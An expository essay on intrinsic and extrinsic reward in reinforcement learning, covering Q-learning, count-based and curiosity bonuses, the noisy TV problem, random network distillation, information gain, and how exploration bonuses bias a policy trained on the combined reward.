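# Intrinsic and Extrinsic Reward in Reinforcement Learning: What Guides Exploration and What the Learned Policy Keeps

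## What reward does in training, and what makes a reward intrinsic

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Reward is a number the agent receives after each action it takes in its environment. Usually this number scores the agent on a task that a designer wants done, such as winning a game, and researchers call it extrinsic reward, or task reward. Since about 1990 they have also trained agents on intrinsic reward, which is most often given for encountering something new or surprising, whether or not it helps with the task. On the usual account, intrinsic reward only guides the agent's exploration, and the resulting behavior does not reflect it. Whether this is true depends on what reward does to an agent.

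### From reward to policy

At each time step the agent observes a state, which describes its situation (its position in a maze, for example), and takes an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a reward. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions. Today the policy is usually a neural network that takes in the state and outputs a probability for each action.

A good policy may have to give up reward now to get more later, so the agent tries to maximize the return, a sum of rewards over time in which a reward k steps away is multiplied by γ^k. The discount factor γ is between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less. Suppose a corridor takes three steps to walk and gives rewards of 0, 0 and 10. With γ = 0.9, the return is 0 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.81 × 10 = 8.1. The corridor is therefore a better choice than a side door at the start that gives a reward of 5 immediately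 and ends the episode.

The agent doesn't know this at the outset. It has to learn a value function, an estimate of the return it can expect from a state or from an action in a state. One standard method, Q-learning, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) for every state s and action a. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, use the method in this form:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α)·Q(s, a) + α·[r + γ·max Q(s′, b)]

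Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the next state, the maximum runs over the actions b available there, and α is a learning rate. The update moves the old estimate a fraction α of the way toward the quantity in brackets. In the corridor, with α = 0.5 and all estimates starting at zero, the first walk raises the value of the last step to 5 and leaves the others at zero. The second walk raises the last step to 7.5 and the middle one to 2.25, because the last step already had a value of 5 when the middle one was updated. The first step stays at zero until the third walk, which raises it to about 1.01. After many walks the three values settle at 8.1, 9 and 10. Barto (2012), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of an early backgammon move that sets up a much later win. Once the value function reflects that connection, the move earns credit as soon as the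 program makes it.

Reward appears once in the update, inside the brackets. The agent needs only the Q values to choose an action. Other methods adjust the policy network directly, making an action more probable when it turns out better than the value function predicted, but reward still enters through the update. If an engineer stops training and disconnects the reward, the policy will therefore usually act just as before. The exceptions are agents that keep learning while in use and networks that take recent rewards as input.

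In a trivial sense, every reward, including task reward, is absent from the finished policy. Only its effect on the network's weights remains. Anyone who says that intrinsic reward in particular drops out must therefore mean something stronger.

The bracketed target in Q-learning is calculated as if the agent will take the best next action, whatever it actually does. Q-learning can therefore use experience from a different policy, even a random one, which is called off-policy learning. On-policy learning estimates how well the current policy is doing, so it needs experience from that policy and must correct for the difference before using experience from any other. A policy that never receives intrinsic reward, but learns from the exploration of one that does, has to learn off-policy.

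### When task reward is too rare to learn from

The corridor agent could learn because it reached the reward of 10 on its first walk. If it had never got there, every update would have left its Q values at zero. The simplest remedy is to act at random some of the time. Singh, Lewis and Barto's agents do this with a rule called ε-greedy, taking a random action with probability ε and otherwise the action with the highest Q value.

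Random exploration can fail badly in DeepSea, a test environment used in *Decoupled Reinforcement Learning to Stabilise Intrinsically-Motivated Exploration* (Schäfer, Christianos and colleagues, 2022). DeepSea is a grid of N rows and N columns. The agent starts at the top left and drops one row per step, moving left or right. Which of its two actions moves it right varies randomly from row to row. Reaching the goal at the bottom right gives a reward of 1, each move right carries a penalty of 0.01/N, and moves left carry no penalty. The episode ends after N steps. The best possible return is 0.99, which the agent earns only by moving right at every step. An agent that picks actions at random does this on average once in 1,024 episodes when N is 10, and about once in a billion episodes when N is 30, the largest grid in the study.

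Learning from the reward makes the goal even harder to reach. Until the agent has found the goal, the only rewards it receives are small penalties for moving right, so it learns to go left. An ε-greedy agent with ε = 0.1 that has learned this goes right with probability 0.05 at each step, so its chance of crossing even the ten-row grid is about one in ten trillion.

The remedy under study here is to pay the agent for something it can find sooner:

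r = r_ext + λ·r_int

The combined reward r is the extrinsic reward plus a weight λ times the intrinsic reward. *Adaptive Correlation-Weighted Intrinsic Rewards for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this formula as widely adopted and notes that researchers typically fix the weight in advance and tune it by hand. In the ten-row DeepSea, each step to the right carries a penalty of 0.001. If the agent earns an intrinsic reward of 1 for entering a cell it has never visited, and λ is 0.01, the weighted bonus is ten times the penalty. The net reward for moving right is then positive as long as the move reaches a new cell. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) makes the general point that when task reward is sparse and delayed, the agent gets almost no feedback about which behavior leads to success, and intrinsic reward gives it a continuous signal.

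Because returns are sums of rewards, the return under the combined reward r is the task return plus λ times the intrinsic return. A value function trained on r estimates this combined return, and a policy trained on r is optimized for it. The formula does not phase out the intrinsic part over time.

### From hungry rats to curious programs

The word "intrinsic" comes from psychology. Clark Hull, whose theory was influential from the 1940s, traced all behavior to bodily needs such as hunger and thirst, either directly or because an animal has learned to associate something with their relief. Barto reviews observations that did not fit this theory. Hungry rats would sometimes explore an unfamiliar space rather than eat, and would cross an electrified grid to explore it. In a 1950 study by Harry Harlow, whom later psychologists credit with introducing the term "intrinsic motivation", rhesus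 monkeys worked for hours at mechanical puzzles without any external reward. Learned association was a poor explanation because children explore very soon after birth, before they could have formed the association, and because exploring stays appealing when no food follows, whereas a learned attraction would fade. Psychologists therefore distinguish extrinsic motivation, doing something for a separate reward such as a prize or a high grade, from intrinsic motivation, doing it because it is "inherently interesting or enjoyable".

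Jürgen Schmidhuber applied the idea to reinforcement learning. His later history of the work (Schmidhuber, 2010) dates the first version to 1990. The agent trains a world model, a network that predicts what it will observe next, and receives reward in proportion to the model's errors, so it seeks out situations that the model predicts badly. As the model improves there, the errors and the reward shrink, and the agent gets "bored", in Schmidhuber's word, and moves on. In *Curious Model-Building Control Systems*, Schmidhuber (1991) identified a flaw in this method. Where the world is truly random, the errors never shrink and the agent stays there. He proposed rewarding improvement in the model's reliability instead, and added this to any external reward, which gives the combined reward with λ = 1. In a test world of 100 states, some of them random, the model's error fell up to ten times faster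 than when the agent explored at random. The test measured the quality of the model and involved no external task, so it did not show how such a reward affects an agent that has one.

The same learning system handled both kinds of reward. Barto quotes another of Schmidhuber's 1991 papers on this point: "There is no need for devising a separate system". This was an engineering strength, and it also meant that curiosity and task reward shaped the same policy in the original design.

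### Four ways to draw the line

What, then, makes a reward intrinsic? Researchers give at least four answers, and they don't always pick out the same rewards.

Intrinsic reward is most commonly defined by who computes it. Schäfer and colleagues define intrinsic rewards as those the agent computes, and extrinsic rewards as those the environment provides. Barto argues that this can't be right for animals, because their reward signals are all produced inside the body. A rat gets food from outside, and its brain turns the food into a reward signal whose strength depends on how hungry the rat is. The component that issues rewards, which Barto calls the critic, is therefore inside the organism. It is outside the "agent" only if that word means the part of the organism that learns from reward. In slides in *Reinforcement Learning*, Sutton and Barto assign reward computation to the environment because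 the agent cannot change it at will. By that standard, a curiosity reward comes from the environment as much as a game score does. In software, where a reward is computed is even less useful for telling the two kinds apart, since ordinary code in the training program may compute both.

We can fix this answer by asking what the reward is computed from instead of where it is computed. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (Belikov, 2026) requires an intrinsic reward to depend only on what the agent observes during its lifetime, and not on hidden facts about the environment. *VendiRL* (2025) describes intrinsic rewards as evaluating variables internal to the agent, such as the parameters of a network it is training. These descriptions suggest a test in which two agents with different pasts take the same step in the same state. A game score gives both agents the same reward, while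 a novelty reward gives more to the one that has never been in that state before.

A second answer defines intrinsic reward by its relation to the task. The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) ties extrinsic reward directly to the task objective and describes intrinsic reward as often disentangled from it. If a reward is independent of the task, it can stay the same when the task changes. *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, by Singh, Barto and Chentanez, describes a reward meant to have this property. The agent lives in a simulated playroom with a light switch, a ball, a bell, buttons for music and a toy monkey, and it earns intrinsic reward when the light or sound changes in a way it did not predict. The monkey cries out only if the room is dark, the music is on and the bell rings, which takes 14 actions in the right order. An agent rewarded only for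 the cry had difficulty learning this. An agent that also had the intrinsic reward first learned to work the light, the music and the bell, and then reached the cry in far fewer steps, although the intrinsic reward did not encode any connection between the light switch and the monkey. But the reward was only partly independent of the task, because the designers chose to reward changes in light and sound, and the task depended on both.

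The third candidate, purpose, doesn't work as a definition of intrinsic reward. Most of the rewards in this literature are meant to make the agent explore, but that is the designer's intention, and it can't be identified from the reward's value. Researchers also disagree about the purpose. Barto thinks it is competence, meaning skills that will be useful in many later tasks, and contrasts this with Schmidhuber's view that it is a better world model.

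The fourth answer is that intrinsic reward fades, which is true of some intrinsic rewards but not all. Schäfer and colleagues write that such rewards are designed to diminish as exploration proceeds, and the playroom agent's reward from the light switch did fade once it could predict the result. *VendiRL* makes the weaker claim that intrinsic rewards typically change over time, which allows for exceptions such as empowerment. Empowerment measures how much an agent's choice of action determines what happens next, and some researchers use it as an intrinsic reward. Belikov calculates that it is 2 bits in the central cell of a grid, where each of four moves leads to a different neighboring cell. It depends on the layout of the grid and the available moves, so it stays at 2 bits however often the agent visits the cell. Empowerment also fails the check with the two agents, unless their estimates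 of it differ.

An intrinsic reward is one that the agent can compute from its own experience or predictions, without reference to whether it has done the task. A bonus is an intrinsic reward that a designer adds to encourage exploration. Some bonuses fade, but this has to be established case by case.

### Hard cases

Many training methods include an entropy bonus, which rewards the agent for keeping its choice of action random. If four actions are equally likely, the entropy is 2 bits, and if one action is certain, it is zero. The bonus is intrinsic by most of the tests, because the agent computes it from its own policy without reference to the task, and its purpose is exploration. But it is intrinsic only in a weak sense, because it rewards a way of acting rather than discovery, which is what curiosity rewards. Nothing the agent encounters in the world makes the bonus larger or smaller.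 It falls as the policy becomes less random, not as things become familiar, and the bonus itself counteracts that fall. It normally disappears because an engineer has reduced its weight. A language model's confidence in its own answer, which can also serve as a reward, is likewise computed from the model's own policy.

A hand-made shaping reward is not intrinsic. Suppose a designer gives a maze robot 0.1 for every step that brings it closer to the exit. This reward relies on the designer's knowledge of where the exit is, so it would be wrong for a different exit. It has the same purpose as an exploration bonus, which is to help the agent find a rare success, and the same drawback, which is that it rewards something other than what the designer ultimately wants.

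Singh, Lewis and Barto focus on that feature, and their work is the hardest case for any neat division between intrinsic and extrinsic reward. They separate the reward the agent learns from and the objective by which someone judges the agent, which the usual setup treats as the same. The objective is a fitness function F, which assigns a score to the agent's entire history h. The optimal reward function for a given agent and range of environments is the one that leads the agent to the highest expected F(h), whether or not it resembles F.

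In one experiment, a simulated agent lives for 75,000 steps on a 6 × 6 grid with food in one corner and water in another. Fitness rises by one for each step on which the agent is not hungry. Water adds no fitness, but a thirsty agent cannot eat. The experiment tested 3,240 reward functions, each assigning a number to every combination of hunger and thirst. Many produced higher fitness than any reward based on fitness alone, and all of these penalized thirst. The size of the penalty mattered a good deal. Fitness peaked when the reward for being both hungry and thirsty was 0.04 lower than the reward for being only hungry. When relief from thirst was too rewarding, agents drank instead of eating.

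In a second world the food was inside boxes, and in one condition it appeared only in the second half of the agent's 20,000-step life. For the first 10,000 steps, nothing the agent did could raise its fitness. The best of 54,000 reward functions penalized hunger less when the agent was beside a half-open box (−0.01) than otherwise (−0.05). Agents trained on this reward spent the first half of their lives learning to open boxes and ate as soon as the food appeared, while agents trained on fitness alone had to start learning then.

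Barto, citing later work by Sorg, Singh and Lewis, explains that a reward other than the true objective can serve that objective better because the agent has too little information or time, and a well-chosen reward partly makes up for the lack. With the penalty for thirst, the agent doesn't have to discover through long chains of updates that water matters for food.

The paper labels the water reward "extrinsic" and the box reward "intrinsic", though both are fixed tables that turn the agent's condition into a number. They differ in how obviously they serve fitness. Barto therefore concludes that rewards lie on a continuum, from those closely tied to evolutionary success to those whose connection with it is indirect and uncertain. That seems right for animals, but the working definition above is still usable for an artificial agent, because a designer has written down a task reward and we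 can check whether any other reward refers to the task.

### Three meanings of "dropped"

The claim that intrinsic reward is dropped once it has served its purpose can mean three things, each a claim about something different.

It may mean that the reward **fades**. Schäfer and colleagues describe the hope behind many bonuses: the agent should become less curious over time while exploitation, the use of what it has learned, gradually takes over. In the formula, r_int approaches zero and the combined reward becomes the task reward. Knowing that r_int is small late in training isn't enough to tell how it affected the policy earlier.

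Some methods train a separate policy that never receives the intrinsic reward. Schäfer and colleagues train an exploration policy on the combined reward and, off-policy, a task policy on extrinsic reward alone. The intrinsic bonus can stay large because it never enters the updates of the task policy, which is the one the designer means to keep. The much earlier playroom agent had a similar separation. Its intrinsic reward updated the values that decided what to do next, but not the values inside individual skills, such as turning on the light.

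Or it may mean that the reward **has a form that cannot change the optimal policy**, the policy with the highest expected return. Such a reward can stay in the training signal of a single policy permanently at full strength, because any policy that is optimal for the task reward is also optimal for the two rewards combined. The standard example is potential-based shaping, which adds the discounted change in a score attached to states. The guarantee applies only to the optimal policy, and training may find a different one.

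The reward for half-open boxes fits none of the three descriptions. It never fades, the agent learns its only policy from it, and its form doesn't guarantee that the best policy stays the same. It was also the best of the 54,000 rewards the designers tried, by their measure.

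## How novelty and surprise are measured, and whether they fade

An intrinsic reward that shrinks to zero stops contributing to the combined reward, so no one has to remove it. Whether it shrinks depends on its formula and the agent's environment.

### Counting visits

The simplest bonus depends on how often the agent has been in a state. If N(s) is the number of visits to state s, the bonus is

r_int = 1/√N(s)

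The bonus is 1 on the first visit to a state, 0.1 on the hundredth and 0.01 on the ten-thousandth. The square root comes from statistics. Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016) explain in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* that the uncertainty in an estimate is proportional to 1/√N after N observations, so the bonus shrinks as the agent has less left to learn about the state.

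This bonus fades toward zero with each further visit to a state, but the total grows without limit. Over 10,000 visits to one state, an agent collects almost 200.

Plain counting breaks down when the state is an image, because almost no screen of a video game appears twice and nearly every count is zero. Bellemare and colleagues therefore infer a "pseudo-count" from a density model, a program that assigns a probability to each screen based on those it has already seen. Let ρ be the probability of a screen just before the model trains on it, and ρ′ the probability just after. If the model were simply counting, ρ would equal N/n and ρ′ would equal (N + 1)/(n + 1), where n is the number of screens so far. Solving these two equations for N gives

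N̂ = ρ(1 − ρ′)/(ρ′ − ρ)

If one viewing raises a screen's probability from 0.10 to 0.11, the pseudo-count is 8.9. If it raises the probability from 0.001 to 0.01, the pseudo-count is only 0.11, so the screen still counts as almost unseen. Montezuma's Revenge is an Atari game with very rare rewards, and most published agents had scored close to zero on it. With a bonus of 0.05/√(N̂ + 0.01), an agent learned to get through 15 of the 24 rooms on the first level.

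A pseudo-count bonus fades only if the density model learns more and more slowly, as *Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models* (2017) states. If the model instead always moves its probabilities 1% of the way toward the latest screen, a screen that makes up a tenth of the agent's experience has a pseudo-count of about 9.9 however long training lasts, so its bonus stops falling.

### Surprise and the noisy TV

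Counts measure novelty, which is how rarely the agent has encountered a state. Surprise is how badly the agent predicted what happened. Gruaz, Modirshanechi and colleagues make the difference precise in *Merits of Curiosity*. Novelty depends only on the state the agent reaches, while surprise also depends on the previous state and action. If the agent has a good map, a room it has never entered can be novel without being surprising. The outcome of a coin toss remains surprising no matter how many tosses the agent has seen.

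The standard formula for surprise is

r_int = −log p(s′ | s, a)

where p is the probability that the agent's model gave to the next state s′. With logarithms to base 2, an outcome with probability 1/2 earns 1 bit and a certain outcome earns nothing. Many programs use a network that makes a single prediction instead of assigning probabilities, and they reward its squared error.

Predicting raw images is a poor basis for this reward. Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, give the example of leaves moving in a breeze. No model will predict where each leaf goes, so the agent remains curious about them, though they make no difference to it. Their Intrinsic Curiosity Module (ICM) uses two networks to get around this. An inverse model receives a summary φ of the states before and after a step, and learns to work out which action the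 agent took. Since the leaves give no clue to the action, the summary can leave them out. A forward model then predicts the next summary from the current one and the action, and its error is the bonus:

r_int = (η/2)·‖φ̂(s′) − φ(s′)‖²

Here φ̂(s′) is the predicted summary, φ(s′) the actual one and η a scaling factor.

Prediction error combines *epistemic* uncertainty, which more data would remove, with *aleatoric* uncertainty, which is randomness that no amount of data would remove. Only the epistemic part shrinks as the agent learns. If the reward is surprise, measured as negative log probability, an agent with a perfect model of a random event still earns the entropy of that event on average. For example, if pressing a button switches a TV to one of eight equally likely channels, the agent earns 3 bits per press, no matter how many times it has pressed the button.

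This is the noisy TV problem, a version of the flaw that Schmidhuber identified in 1991. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) tested it in a maze of nine rooms, where an agent had to reach a goal worth a reward of 1. With task reward alone, the agent never found the goal. With a curiosity bonus added, it typically learned to reach the goal every time. The researchers then put a TV in the maze and gave the agent an action that changed the channel at random. Learning slowed drastically, although some agents eventually reached the goal consistently.

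ICM's summary did not prevent this. It can ignore leaves, but it keeps the picture on the screen, because the agent's own action changes the channel and the picture helps the inverse model identify that action. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) describes this weakness as giving the agent a remote control. The TV also becomes relatively more attractive over time, because the bonus for exploring the maze shrinks as the maze becomes familiar and the bonus for the TV does not.

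This can happen without a TV. In a later experiment on Montezuma's Revenge, the game sometimes repeated the agent's previous action at random. An agent rewarded for prediction error went back and forth between two rooms because it could never predict whether one more step would take it over the boundary. Its average score was 400, compared with 2,497 for an agent with no bonus.

### Predicting a random network

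That experiment comes from Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, who proposed a prediction problem with no randomness in the answer. Random network distillation (RND) starts with a target network f, whose weights are random and never change. A second network f̂ trains to reproduce the target's output on the observations the agent meets. The bonus is the remaining error:

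r_int = ‖f̂(s′) − f(s′)‖²

The target always gives the same output for the same observation, so f̂ can learn it. The error is large for observations unlike any that f̂ has trained on, so RND measures novelty, even though it uses a prediction error to do so. In a test on handwritten digits, f̂ trained mostly on zeros, plus a few examples of another digit. Its error on new images of that other digit fell as the number of examples rose. On Montezuma's Revenge, an RND agent that estimated intrinsic and task returns separately had an average score of 8,152.

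Burda and colleagues write that this reward disappears over time. *Self-supervised network distillation* (2023) warns that it can disappear before exploration is complete, because the predictor f̂ may become good enough to match the target even on states the agent has hardly visited. The reward can also persist if the agent watches a screen of white noise, which never shows the same picture twice. Similarly, *BAMDP Shaping* (2024) notes that a bonus that doesn't trap the agent at a TV showing a few preset images in random order could still keep it there forever if the TV showed an endless series of new ones.

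RND implementations divide the bonus by a running estimate of how much intrinsic returns vary, to keep the reward on a consistent scale. If that estimate shrinks along with the prediction errors, the bonus the agent receives fades more slowly than the errors.

*Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) modifies RND by sampling the target's output from a normal distribution, which makes it possible to calculate how the bonus converges. The calculation assumes that the distributions for different states are independent. According to the paper, this assumption may not hold, since a neural network tends to give similar states similar outputs.

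### Bonuses that start afresh each episode

All these bonuses compare an observation with everything the agent has met in its lifetime. Others compare it only with the current episode, such as one attempt at a game level. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) studies one called E3B:

r_int = φ(s)ᵀ C⁻¹ φ(s)

The matrix C is the sum of φφᵀ over the earlier observations in the episode, plus a small constant c times the identity matrix. If each position in a maze has its own entry in φ, the formula reduces to 1/(N + c), where N counts earlier visits in this episode. With c = 0.1, the first visit earns 10, the second 0.91 and the third 0.48. C resets when the next episode begins, so the first visit earns 10 again.

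An episodic bonus is designed to fade within each episode but not across training. It does well where a program generates a new map for every episode, because the agent always has something new to explore. But an agent trained on the combined reward still has an incentive to explore at the end of training.

NovelD, another bonus in the same study, combines the two timescales. It rewards the agent for moving to a state with higher lifetime RND novelty than the last, in proportion to the increase, but only on the first visit to that state in an episode. Resetting the record of visits each episode does not restore lifetime novelty, so this bonus can fade.

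### Rewarding what the agent learns

A more direct way to deal with noise is to reward the change in the agent's beliefs. Suppose the agent has several hypotheses θ about how the world works, with probabilities q(θ) before an observation and p(θ) after it. Information gain is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them:

r_int = Σ p(θ)·log[p(θ)/q(θ)]

An agent tosses a coin that is equally likely to be fair or two-headed. If the coin lands heads, the probability that it is two-headed rises to 2/3, an information gain of 0.08 bits. If it lands tails, it must be fair, a gain of 1 bit. After a tails, every further toss earns 1 bit of surprise but no information gain.

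Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025), in *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, prove that this bonus goes to zero as data accumulate. They assume that the next state is a fixed function of the current state and action plus normally distributed noise, and that the agent's initial beliefs do not rule out the true function. The bonus therefore drops out in the sense that a policy's value under the combined reward converges to its value under the task reward alone. The theorem does not establish which policy training has found by then.

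The fading can be slow. Under one common choice of prior, the rate is n^(−1/(2 + d/α)), where n is the number of observations, d is the number of input dimensions, and α measures how smooth the function is. With α = 2, a thousand times more data makes this quantity ten times smaller if d = 2, but only 2.7 times smaller if d = 10. This rate is for an agent that samples at random, and choosing observations well can improve on it.

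Computing exact information gain takes a lot of computation, so programs often train several networks on the same data and measure how much they disagree. The expected gain is approximately the entropy of their averaged prediction minus the average entropy of their separate predictions. If every network gives a coin a 50% chance of heads, the expected gain is 1 − 1 = 0 bits. If half are certain of heads and half of tails, the averaged prediction is still 50%, but the expected gain is 1 − 0 = 1 bit, because a flip would show which half is wrong.

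Whether a reward for gaining information is guaranteed to fade depends on what the information is about. Belikov distinguishes information about the parameters of the agent's model from information about the current state of the world. An agent that knows a die is fair has no parameters left to learn about it, but still learns which face is up after each throw, gaining ln 6, or about 1.8 nats (natural-log units). A reward for learning the current state can therefore keep the agent throwing the die forever.

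Information gain can also fade too fast. Bellemare and colleagues show that, for density models of a certain kind, the gain from an observation is at most 1/N̂. They combine this with Kolter and Ng's result that no algorithm whose bonus is bounded by a constant times 1/N can guarantee near-optimal behavior in general, because it may stop exploring too early. A bonus that shrinks more slowly, as 1/√N, does allow such guarantees. *EUBRL* (2025) instead uses epistemic uncertainty to direct exploration while limiting the influence of unreliable reward estimates. It proves that, for a standard class of problems, the reward lost while learning is close to the smallest possible.

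Learning progress, Schmidhuber's own remedy, needs no explicit probabilities over hypotheses. It is the fall in prediction error when the model trains on new data:

r_int = e_before − e_after

On pure noise, the expected fall in prediction error is zero. But any single measurement of the fall is noisy and can be negative even when the agent has learned something. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* replaces e_before with the output of a second network, which learns to predict the previous model's typical error, and uses the logarithm of the errors. Under the paper's assumptions, which include normally distributed noise, the resulting bonus is zero exactly when the information gain is zero.

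In a test with images of digits, one image always led to the same next image and another led to a random one. The new bonus reached zero on both after about 150 steps. A method that estimates the randomness and subtracts it took about 400 steps, and until then it gave the two transitions different rewards. In a simulated car task with no noise, the learning-progress agent visited 77% of the possible states, fewer than the 91% visited by an agent using ICM-style features. When one action produced random observations, the learning-progress agent visited 67% and the other agent 13%.

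A faded bonus can also come back. On Montezuma's Revenge, the learning-progress bonus declined as the agent ran out of things to learn in the area it knew, then spiked after about 20 million steps, when the agent entered a new region. A bonus near zero late in training shows that the agent has little left to learn in the places it has been visiting. The bonus may rise again if the agent is put somewhere else.

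Bhaskara and Wang (2026), in *Curiosity-Critic*, try to estimate the noise directly. A network called the critic learns to predict how much error will remain on each transition once the model has learned all it can. The bonus is the current error minus this estimate:

r_int = e(s, a) − ê_final(s, a)

The bonus falls toward zero on noisy transitions as soon as the critic estimates the noise accurately, and on predictable transitions as the model improves. If the critic underestimates the noise somewhere, the bonus there stays high, so the agent keeps returning and collects the data the critic needs to correct its estimate.

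The test environment was a 30 × 30 grid. In one half, each cell always showed the same pattern of 200 black or white pixels, and in the other half the pattern was random on every visit. After 35,000 steps, Bhaskara and Wang measured how well each agent's model predicted the learnable half.

| What the agent was rewarded for | Final error on learnable cells |
|---|---|
| Prediction error | 7.11 |
| RND on the pixel pattern | 6.84 |
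| Rarely visited cells (counts) | 5.59 |
| Learning progress over one update | 2.94 |
| Nothing (random movement) | 2.35 |
| RND on the agent's position | 2.22 |
| Error above the critic's estimate | 1.86 |
| Error above the true noise level | 1.74 |

RND did well or badly depending on whether its input was the agent's position or the random pixels, so a predictable target is not enough to protect it from noise. Simple learning progress was much better than raw error but still worse than moving at random, which is hard to beat on an open grid. Because the experiment used a small world and had no task, it shows which bonuses lead to a good model there, but not yet which lead to a good policy in a large world.

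### The alarm and the display

*When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) uses one small environment to examine whether an agent that maximizes one of these rewards learns as much as it could. A machine has an alarm that rings once after an unknown delay, or never rings. At the start, the agent makes a permanent choice to inspect or play. If it inspects, it learns whether the alarm will ever ring, and then the display turns off. If it plays, it doesn't find out, but the display stays on and the agent can press buttons to choose a digit, which appears in one of two colors at random. The agent knows this rule from the beginning, so it learns nothing from the display. In either mode, the agent will notice the alarm if it rings.

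Inspecting is better than playing in a strong sense, because an agent that has inspected can reproduce, with the right probabilities, everything it would have seen by playing. It tosses a coin for each color and copies its own record of the alarm. An agent that has played can't reproduce the answer it would have got by inspecting, because however long the alarm has been silent, it might still ring later or might never ring, and no method of guessing is right more than half the time in both cases.

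This is a worst-case standard. The paper also gives the agent initial beliefs, under which the alarm has a one-half probability of never ringing and each further step of delay is half as likely as the one before. After ten silent checks, the probability of a later ring falls to 1 in 1,025. An agent that plays therefore soon becomes nearly certain that the alarm will never ring, and it gives up little on average. Even so, several common rewards give it no reason to inspect.

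**Visit counts.** The machine's observations have four possible labels, 0 to 3, and the bonus is 1/√(N + 1), where N is the number of times the label has already appeared. After inspection, the agent sees almost only zeros and collects about 200 over 10,000 steps. If it plays, it can spread its observations over several labels and collect about 340. Viteri and colleagues prove that playing is the only optimal choice whenever the agent adds up its rewards over 64 steps or more. The bonus for each label fades as that label becomes common, but the agent still plays because inspecting earns even less. With no time limit, both totals are infinite, so the objective no longer favors either choice.

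When the reward is **prediction error**, the first observation gives 2 bits on average whether or not the agent plays. After that, an agent that plays receives 1 bit from the random color every time the display changes, forever, while a dark display gives nothing. Playing is therefore optimal for every discount factor between 0 and 1.

**Empowerment** rewards the agent for how much its actions determine what it observes. The reward is 1 bit while the display is on, because the agent chooses between two digits. The agent again plays, because when the display is off, its buttons do nothing and the reward is zero.

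Information gain favors inspection here for every discount factor below 1 and every finite number of steps. So do three other rewards for changes in belief, including the Brier reward, which is the sum of squared changes in the probabilities, and the sum of absolute changes. These two differ in a second example, where the agent can learn four hidden bits all at once or learn only three, one at a time. Information gain is 4 bits for the complete answer and 3 for the partial one. The sum of absolute changes is 1.875 for the complete answer, but 1 for each of the three smaller steps, for a total of 3. An agent maximizing absolute changes therefore chooses the partial answer. The Brier reward, like information gain, favors the complete answer.

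Viteri and colleagues then prove that information gain and the Brier reward both give strictly more reward to any policy that learns strictly more, provided that there are finitely many possible worlds, each with some initial probability, and the agent adds up its rewards without discounting. The alarm example violates the first condition because there are infinitely many possible delays. Without discounting, its total information gain is 2 bits for every policy, whether or not it inspects, because an agent that watches forever ends up, on average, with no uncertainty. The guarantee for information gain still holds for some infinite sets of worlds, under further mathematical conditions.

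They also construct a score that rewards every such improvement for any set of worlds. The score is 1 minus a weighted sum of errors, one for each experiment the agent could have performed. Each error measures how badly the agent's own history can stand in for that experiment. No algorithm can compute such a score in general, but a version of it can be computed for interactions of three steps. Policies chosen with this version had lower error than those chosen with the Brier reward in 18 of 22 small sets of worlds, equal error in two, and higher error in two. These errors were measured on four-step experiments that had not been used to choose the policies.

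## What happens when both rewards train one policy

Most programs that use an exploration bonus train a single policy on the combined reward, so the bonus is used wherever the task reward is. *Adaptive Correlation-Weighted Intrinsic Rewards for Reinforcement Learning* uses it in the targets for the value function, the advantages (how much better an action turned out than the value function predicted) and the updates to the policy network. As long as the program gives the bonus, actions that lead to it become more probable, just as actions that lead to task reward do.

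### A door and a room

Suppose an agent makes one choice per episode. It can go through a familiar door for a task reward of 1, or enter a new room, which gives no task reward but earns a bonus of 2/√N on the Nth visit. The bonus is 2 on the first visit, 1.41 on the second and 1.15 on the third, so the room gives more reward than the door each time. On the fourth visit the bonus is 1, the same as the door's reward. A fifth visit would earn only 0.89, so after four visits the door gives more reward.

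Each time the agent visits the room, it gives up a task reward of 1. This can be worthwhile, because the room might have contained a reward of 10. The total it gives up depends on d, the task reward behind the door. The tie comes at visit n when 2/√n = d, so n = (2/d)². If d falls from 1 to 0.1, the tie moves from visit 4 to visit 400, and the total task reward given up rises from about 4 to about 40. If the door gives nothing, the agent keeps choosing the room forever, however small the room's bonus becomes.

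If a screen in the room shows a new random picture on every visit, and the agent gets a constant reward of 1.2 for surprise, the room always gives a higher combined reward than the door. More training won't help, because the agent's policy is already the best one for the combined reward, even though it is the worst one for the task.

*Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2022) calls the combined objective biased because the policy with the highest combined return need not have the highest task return. In the paper's small navigation game, one spot at the top of the map gives a reward of 1 for every step the agent spends there, while red dots appear at new random places in a corridor at the bottom in each episode. The dots continue to produce an RND bonus, and agents trained on the combined reward collected less task reward than agents trained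 without the bonus.

A bonus that fades is easier to justify, especially one that shrinks as 1/√N, which comes with guarantees of near-optimal behavior. But the proofs for the older algorithms that Caron and colleagues cite apply to small environments, where a program can count every state and action exactly and recompute all its values as the counts change.

### What the example leaves out

The agent in the example chooses using the exact reward for its next visit to the room. A learning agent has only an estimate based on earlier visits, which is too high when the bonus is shrinking. With the Q-learning update, a learning rate of 0.1 and a starting estimate of 2 for the room, the agent stops choosing the room after fifteen visits, the last of which gives a reward of 0.52. With a learning rate of 0.5, it stops after six. The lag is longer if the room lies at the end of a corridor, because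 the estimate for each step of the corridor falls only after the estimate for the next step has fallen.

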